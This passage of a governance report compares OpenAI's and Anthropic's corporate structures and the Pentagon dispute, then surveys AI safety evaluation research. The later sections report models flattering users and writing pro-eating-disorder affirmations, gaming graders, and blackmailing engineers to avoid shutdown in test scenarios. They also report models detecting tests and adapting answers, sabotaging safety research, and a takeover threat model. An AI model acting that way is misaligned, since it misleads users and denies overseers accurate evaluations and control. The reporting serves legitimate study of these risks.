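OpenAI also had until late October to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment met Delaware's version of that requirement. California's version is less clear. It calls for one more "current" Foundation director to serve only there, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI's account of its structure fits that reading, since it described a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation's board. If an existing director had also left the company's board, the overlap would have shrunk from nine people to eight. Even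 the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough.

### The word "safely" and the campaign's report card

The campaign's strongest accusation is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its aim as AI that "safely" benefits humanity, and Fortune reported in February 2026 that the word had disappeared. The OpenAI Foundation now says its mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

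OpenAI had already used that wording in its 2018 charter. The memorandum also kept the mission unchanged in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which has more legal force than a sentence on a tax form. The Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, found OpenAI compliant on this point. The missing word may reveal something about the company's priorities, but the rule that directors must ignore profit on safety questions constrains them far more.

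The *OpenAI Report Card* also makes a mistake that favors its case. It states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team right before the Hugging Face attack, but the disputed change came afterward. The campaign argues more convincingly that having two separate directors out of 11 met the requirement but not its purpose.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report card publicly, but it did respond to California's lawsuit, which makes some of the same complaints about safety. A spokesperson said the state was singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

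### How xAI dropped its public benefit

A company without an outside guardian can give up its public purpose. Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped that status without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. Few people noticed, and a year later, in his letter about OpenAI's restructuring, Altman still named xAI as an example of an AI lab that was a PBC.

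Delaware law also makes it easy to remove the public benefit from a company's charter. If the board agrees, a majority of the stockholders' votes is normally enough, so a founder who controls the board and a majority of the votes can do it at will. The stockholders who might object are also the most likely to profit from the change.

OpenAI Group could not do the same without the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation would also have to give California 21 days' notice, so the attorney general could go to court first. But nine of the 11 Foundation directors who would consider the request also sit on OpenAI Group's board, which would be making it.

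## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing, 2021 to 2026

At OpenAI, most of the directors responsible for the nonprofit's mission also sit on the company's board. Anthropic separates these roles. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) own no Anthropic shares and don't manage the company, but they elect most of its directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept that arrangement and gave its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on nearly all other matters.

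### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues because they disagreed with its leaders about the company's direction. They founded Anthropic in 2021. In many accounts, they left because of OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, but Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said commercial work was not the problem, and that it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue against someone else's.

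The founders set up a public benefit corporation (PBC) instead of a nonprofit, and they did not cap investors' profits. Anthropic said in its announcement of the trust that good safety research required frontier models, and that commercial success would help pay for them. But it also thought PBC law was too weak. The general public never agreed to the risks of AI development and cannot bargain over them the way customers and suppliers bargain with a developer over price and terms. Only stockholders can hold a PBC's directors to account, so the founders wanted a stockholder whose job was to look after the mission.

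Anthropic included an early version of its trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in the documents for its first major funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime Anthropic had corporate lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the design.

### How the trust works

The trust gets its power from Class T shares, a special class of stock that Anthropic created and gave entirely to the trust when it closed its third major funding round in 2023. The shares carry no claim on profits but let the trust elect and remove some directors. The number of directors it could elect would rise over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years regardless of how much it raised. Investors in that round and later ones also got a board seat of their own. Anthropic phased in the trust's power so that it could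 correct mistakes in an untested design, and because it thought young companies often work best when they answer to few people.

The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen new members in consultation with Anthropic. Citing the final share prospectus, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trustees choose members by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so the company's leaders can argue against a candidate before the trustees make the appointment.

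Trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic strikes the balance that public benefit corporation law requires of its directors. They therefore have no duty to put safety first, unlike OpenAI Group's directors when they decide a safety question.

Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer who studied the company's charter, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The trust cannot veto these actions itself, but the notice gives it time to act through its directors.

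Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to end it, or change it and its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, because Anthropic would have more experience with the design and more would be at stake.

### Three years to a board majority

In February 2026, ahead of its deadline, the trust gained the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. By the spring it had filled all four seats. It lost its majority in May, when one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. In early October the trust still had not replaced him.

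The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. For more than four months, Dario Amodei and the other two stockholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's three. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority at any time by filling the seat, and investors had not taken that majority away.

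Only one of the five original trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, was also one of the original five. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined the trust, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

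The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whom Anthropic introduced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. One seat is vacant. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), Kahn expected the stock market listing to put growing pressure on this structure.

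### The private trust agreement

For about three years, outsiders could not read the agreement governing the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders opposed.

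The missing number mattered because it could determine whether investors were able to end the trust on their own. If founders and staff who supported the trust held 20% of the votes, for example, investors could override them at a threshold of 75% but not at 85%.

loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust in the company's charter. Converting Class T shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, and loops urged Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic did so on October 26, 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its filing for the listing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The complaint had been fair. Anthropic had presented the trust as a protection for the public, and the public could not see how easily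 stockholders could remove it.

### The shares of the listed company

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed a plan to give the founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic later asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on October 26, described the company's structure, which has five classes of stock, as "novel". The final prospectus kept the same division of power.

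| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
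| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most stockholder questions and elects the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders can fill those three seats without anyone else's support. The trust chooses the other four directors, although one of them needs an additional approval.

The founders' power does not depend on the size of their stakes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% and still control the Class F share.

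If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their 50.1% of the vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the public in effect decides. For example, if Class A holders split 70% to 30% on a proposal, the founders' votes do too. The founders lose this share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

Class A holders would then control the general vote, and the trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the directors would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third would face election each year. This slows a hostile buyer but also makes directors less responsive to ordinary stockholders. Class T has no expiry date. If it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on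 public benefit, though these are hard to enforce.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. As a drug executive, Narasimhan has experience of holding back a product until tests show it is safe. But an AI researcher chairs OpenAI's committee, and agreements with two states back that committee's power. Anthropic did not have to reach such agreements because it was never a charity.

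Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $83, above the $70 to $78 that investors had been told to expect, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale to seven technology companies, all of which received Class N shares with no general vote.

### A board split over a profitable release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $5 billion in its first three months. Tests have left doubts about whether it would help attackers, and the trust's four directors want to delay its release by three months to improve the safeguards. Dario Amodei and the other two directors want to release it now.

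If every seat is filled, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. If Amodei refused to comply, the same majority could dismiss him as chief executive. He would probably remain a director, because the founders' share elects the directors not chosen by the trust. If one of the trust's seats were vacant, the vote would be tied at three to three. Under the rule in force before the listing, Amodei could then break the tie and release the model.

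The founders cannot replace the trust's directors, but the trustees can. If one of the four sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace that director with someone who favored a delay. But they would have to find out about the dispute and act before the launch. Neither example of advance notice in loops would cover an ordinary product release.

Public stockholders could not change the outcome by voting. Those with at least $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, could sue over how the directors had balanced their duties. The court would judge the directors by the lenient test that Vice Chancellor Cook applied to MPower, whichever side had won.

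Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but they have no general vote either. Suppliers instead have some influence through contracts. Broadcom provides chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on them, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. After the listing, Google still had up to $10 billion to provide, subject to conditions. Rijo found that Google's financing agreement allows for revenue targets, which a delayed launch could make harder to reach. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

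Anthropic could probably afford one delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds before the listing at about $131 billion. The $117 billion it expected to keep from the listing would bring that to $248 billion, compared with about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 30. But its total commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, come to roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Anthropic can meet those only if its revenue keeps growing or it raises more money, so repeated delays would be much harder to afford.

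Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. An alliance like the one that restored Altman at OpenAI in 2023 could win at Anthropic through a formal vote, without threatening to destroy the company. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so people leaving for a rival could not decide the vote. The remaining staff may still have a financial reason to favor the release if they own ordinary shares.

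The trust's directors could also be the less careful side. In October they were Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, none of whom built their reputation in AI safety. If Amodei wanted to wait and all four of the trust's directors wanted to launch, Anthropic would release the model unless the founders and staff overruled them. The structure determines who wins such a dispute, but it does not ensure that the more careful side has the votes.

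### What the structure protects against

Anthropic's defenders see the founders' share as protection from investors, and strong evidence supports this view. Class A holders cannot win a general vote without some of the founders' votes. Anthropic disclosed this in its prospectus, and investors still paid more than the expected price.

Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will accept having very little control over a fast-growing AI company, which weakens OpenAI's 2024 argument that they would insist on a more conventional company. The listing does not show that they would accept a profit cap, because Anthropic's public shares have no limit on returns. In June 2026 the law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement with the company if its structure made a listing difficult.

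*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) recognizes this protection but also says it gives a small group authority over AI safety, access and acceptable uses. Anthropic's arrangement is less extreme than the control Elon Musk sought over OpenAI in 2017, because no founder controls the Class F share alone and the trust elects more directors than the founders do. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, who run the company and control much of what the trustees and directors learn about it.

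The founders also face financial pressure. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. If a delayed model made the share price fall by 5%, each would lose about $1 billion on paper. A founder who had already given away 80% of those shares would still lose about $200 million. The trustees own no shares, which is the best argument for giving them the majority of the board.

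AI Lab Watch's criticism that the trust is too weak now needs some revision. The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, and its agreement is public. Its remaining weakness is that the founders and employees can remove it on their own, though outside investors cannot. Fried and Reiter wanted investors to be able to check reckless guardians. That power now belongs mostly to insiders, who may care more about the mission than investors do but have their own reasons to resist outside control.

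Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him. The four know a lot about public health, national security, economics and science, but none is an alignment researcher. They can notice a conflict of interest or a badly run board. They would have more trouble judging whether a model's test results justify a costly delay, and the directors they would have to rely on mostly lack that expertise too.

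The trust could fix some of this without changing the charter. It has a vacancy, which it could fill with someone who understands model testing. It also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), where it could disclose disagreements with management. Anthropic plans to publish this report every year, which is more often than Delaware law requires. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting Amodei on a safety question, so nobody outside the company can tell how the trust would behave in a serious dispute.

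### The Pentagon's demand

Before the listing, Anthropic had faced serious pressure from the US government. The Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to nearly all military uses but kept two limits, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. These limits were contract terms, separate from Anthropic's safety framework.

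In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal summary of the dispute, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense, or to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused on February 26.

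The government did more than cancel a contract. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that President Trump and Hegseth had ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They had also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defense contractors that supply Anthropic with computing power, so enforcing the ban literally could have cut off much of what the company needs to train and run its models.

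Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March | Temporarily blocked the designation before it | Received Anthropic's challenge to the other designation |
| Spring | The government appealed the temporary block | Refused to suspend the designation but sped up the case |
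| August 27 | Set aside the designation | Case still pending |
| September 25 | No new ruling | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin called the government's record of reasons "slim". The appeals court majority, applying the other law, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a national security risk in Pentagon systems. The ruling covered contractors' use of Claude in those systems as well as the Pentagon's own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

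The government was reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that kept control over how the military could use its product. At the appeals court hearing, the government's lawyer said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and that its software might contain restrictions the government did not know about. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought the California court had paid too little attention to the uncertainty that limits on use create for the military.

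That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but a much weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude for civilian work, which could not affect a military operation.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear it, because the full court had reversed similar rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

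Anthropic kept both limits but lost its Pentagon business. It could withstand that loss, since it raised more than $100 billion while one of the designations was still in force. But neither the trust nor the founders' share could have protected it from the government, because they divide power among the people who own and run the company. The government acted first as a customer and then used its legal authority. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might have had to argue in court over whether it could refuse.

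Anthropic's refusal also limited the military's use of Claude more than its use of AI in general. If Turner is right that the limits in Google's April contract do not bind the Pentagon, the military could use another frontier model for work that Anthropic had refused to allow.

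## Why developers cannot confirm that a model will behave as intended, 2025 to 2026

Power over a company's board helps only if the directors can tell which models to hold back. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee both have to rely on test results, and no test can yet confirm how a model will behave once millions of people use it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will always behave as intended. The same problem affects ordinary chatbots.

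### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

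Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to the reward signals that rate a model's responses during reinforcement learning. These signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

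Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main training signal scores an honest critique 8 out of 10 and flattery 5, while users would score the critique 4 and the flattery 9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the critique scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. At 50%, flattery scores higher, 7 to 6, and training encourages it. The change happens at 37.5%, a threshold nobody could find by studying either signal alone.

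The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. But none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a trial, a small number of ordinary users seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each model before release, said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

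OpenAI trusted its numbers over those impressions and finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later admitted the release had been "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. A test can catch a training error only if it measures something the training did not. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had no release test for that rule.

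OpenAI promised to add one. It also promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and trial users were happy. This gives testers' judgment more weight, but it will delay some models over concerns that turn out to be unfounded. The April mistake was tolerable because OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, but withdrawing a model after it had helped someone make a weapon would not undo the harm.

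### Learning to please the grader

Developers want good behavior, but they can reward only what they can measure, such as thumbs-up ratings. An agent rewarded when its software passes a set of tests can write correct software or tamper with the tests. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking or reward gaming. If the developer penalizes the cheating it catches, the agent can still earn the full reward either by working honestly or by cheating undetected, so the reward doesn't show which of these the agent has learned.

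Christiano relied on this problem in his September 2026 warning. He wrote that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, but an agent can get high reward while pursuing a goal they did not intend. Such an agent might undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what it had done. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and he thought the incidents of 2026 suggested that it was more than theoretical.

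He worries more about what happens if AI takes over AI research. Better models would then do more and better research, which would produce still better models. He thinks that within six months of full automation, algorithms could advance further than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He is very unsure when full automation will come, and thinks it could take from several months to several years. But if it leads to superintelligence before alignment becomes much more robust, he expects people to lose control permanently.

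There is good evidence that models learn to pursue scores by improper means. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, described models that searched for grading scripts during tests, including files with names like "grader.py", and reasoned in writing about what the grader would reward. In another case, a configuration error made a UK AISI hacking test impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's own test systems, but did no damage.

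This evidence supports the first half of Christiano's argument better than the second. A model that cheats on an impossible task may have learned a bad habit that appears only in tests, without any lasting goal that would make it resist control elsewhere. But the habit and the goal can produce identical scores, so a developer needs another way to tell them apart. Christiano's argument also doesn't require every model to develop such a goal, because if AI is doing most of the research on its successors, one badly aligned generation could be enough.

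### Whether good behavior carries over to new situations

Developers also train models directly on examples of good conduct. They cannot write an example for every situation, so they need the lesson to generalize to situations the examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested when this happens.

The researchers started from a failure that Anthropic had found a year earlier. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers mostly attribute this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas the scenarios had the models act on their own, using tools. The models apparently drew instead on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.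 One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had built before it published the blackmail test. The model therefore could not have learned about the test from its original training text. The researchers measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios that gave it an incentive to do so. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

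| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with a larger set of examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

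Training the model on examples of the right action reduced misbehavior surprisingly little, even when the scenarios were very similar to the test. Examples that also explained the action reduced it much more. In the most efficient examples, a human user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

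Documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well also helped. In another experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Anyone approving a launch who saw only the blackmail scores would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test risks making misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

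Even a perfect score on a valid test leaves some doubt. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent trials, it could still misbehave 0.3% of the time, since such a model would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Over a million similar situations, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the trials, and Sonnet 4.5 did worst in situations that differed from them.

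Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The earlier results are consistent with this. Kutasov and colleagues had worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and did not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards. They had also found that some training generalizes and some does not, and could not fully explain why.

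### When a model recognizes a test

A test is also less useful if the model can detect it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models often can, and may then give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as they would in daily use. Small inconsistencies, such as unrealistic data or odd replies from a simulated tool, can reveal a test.

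A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly lower its measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 8%. If its successor recognizes 80% of tests but is otherwise the same, they will measure 2%. The developer could honestly report that misbehavior had fallen by three quarters, even though behavior in real use had not changed.

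Hobbhahn's findings suggest that some models behave better because they notice they are being tested. A model did more covert harm when researchers reduced its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. He put awareness at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and at 20.6% for experimental models with more reinforcement learning. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognized a test. Evaluators who search a model's written reasoning for signs of awareness could then find fewer of them even as the problem gets worse.

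Developers can reduce their dependence on tests by watching what models do in real use. OpenAI reportedly monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents look for misbehavior. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning, like those OpenAI added for Astra, are also getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are declining, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

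Interpretability could eventually get around both difficulties, since a researcher who can read a model's internal activity does not have to trust its answers or its written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now works on methods that could help with safety within about 18 months, because it needs to investigate misbehavior that is already happening. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

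### Evidence that alignment is improving

Some of the people most worried about future models think current ones behave fairly well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He wrote this before the incidents of 2026.

If AI takes over AI research, sabotage of safety research would be one of the behaviors that matter most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by having models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. In a later round with newer models, UK AISI found no model that started sabotage without prompting. When given work in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. AISI cautions that its methods are still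 developing and that models are getting better at recognizing evaluations.

The most hopeful evidence comes from using AI to do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

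The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. On a benchmark, or standard test, a model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. They combined the results for several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favors similar gains on all of them. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another counts as 40%. If a model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the combined score is zero, so an agent could not score well by fixing only one narrow version of a problem.

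The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

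Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. The check on general ability was also loose. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, but they passed because the declines were within the margin of error.

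Another experiment is more relevant to Christiano's fear. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on a broad audit of its behavior to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. If a weaker model can align a stronger one, alignment research might keep pace with automated work on capabilities. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which models learn to game rewards.

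A monitor also caught the agents cheating on their own task in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, although they note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Automated researchers also need a benchmark to improve on, and a person has to choose or build it. They could probably have reduced GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had asked them to and given them a good test for it. But OpenAI's release process did not include such a test in April 2025, and there may be no test for a new kind of failure in a future model.

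### Whose values a model should follow

Even if developers could align models reliably, they would still have to decide whose wishes a model should serve. Many people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, at least at first. OpenAI withdrew it, judging that users' longer-term interests mattered more than their immediate reactions. It also conceded that no single default personality could suit 500 million people.

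In 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic experimented with letting the public take part in such decisions. OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but did not commit to following the results. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a small model on the principles that won broad support. These overlapped with the company's own by only about half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

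The experiment showed that public input does not have to make a model worse. Anthropic ran the process and decided what to do with the outcome, so the public had no authority. The company later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution Claude used.

Anthropic's staff write the current constitution. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described his new job as helping to design Claude's character and constitution. Anthropic's *Alignment* web page describes developing the "ideal persona" for Claude as part of the alignment team's work. Under the version of the constitution published in January 2026, Claude should put human oversight of AI ahead of its other values if they conflict. It should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products with Claude, then users. A business may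 limit what Claude does for its users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

That rule would not cover patients whose insurer uses Claude to reject claims over paperwork errors, since the patients are neither the customer nor the user. Under the constitution, Claude should still consider harm to other people, but it must use its own judgment to weigh that harm against the insurer's instructions.

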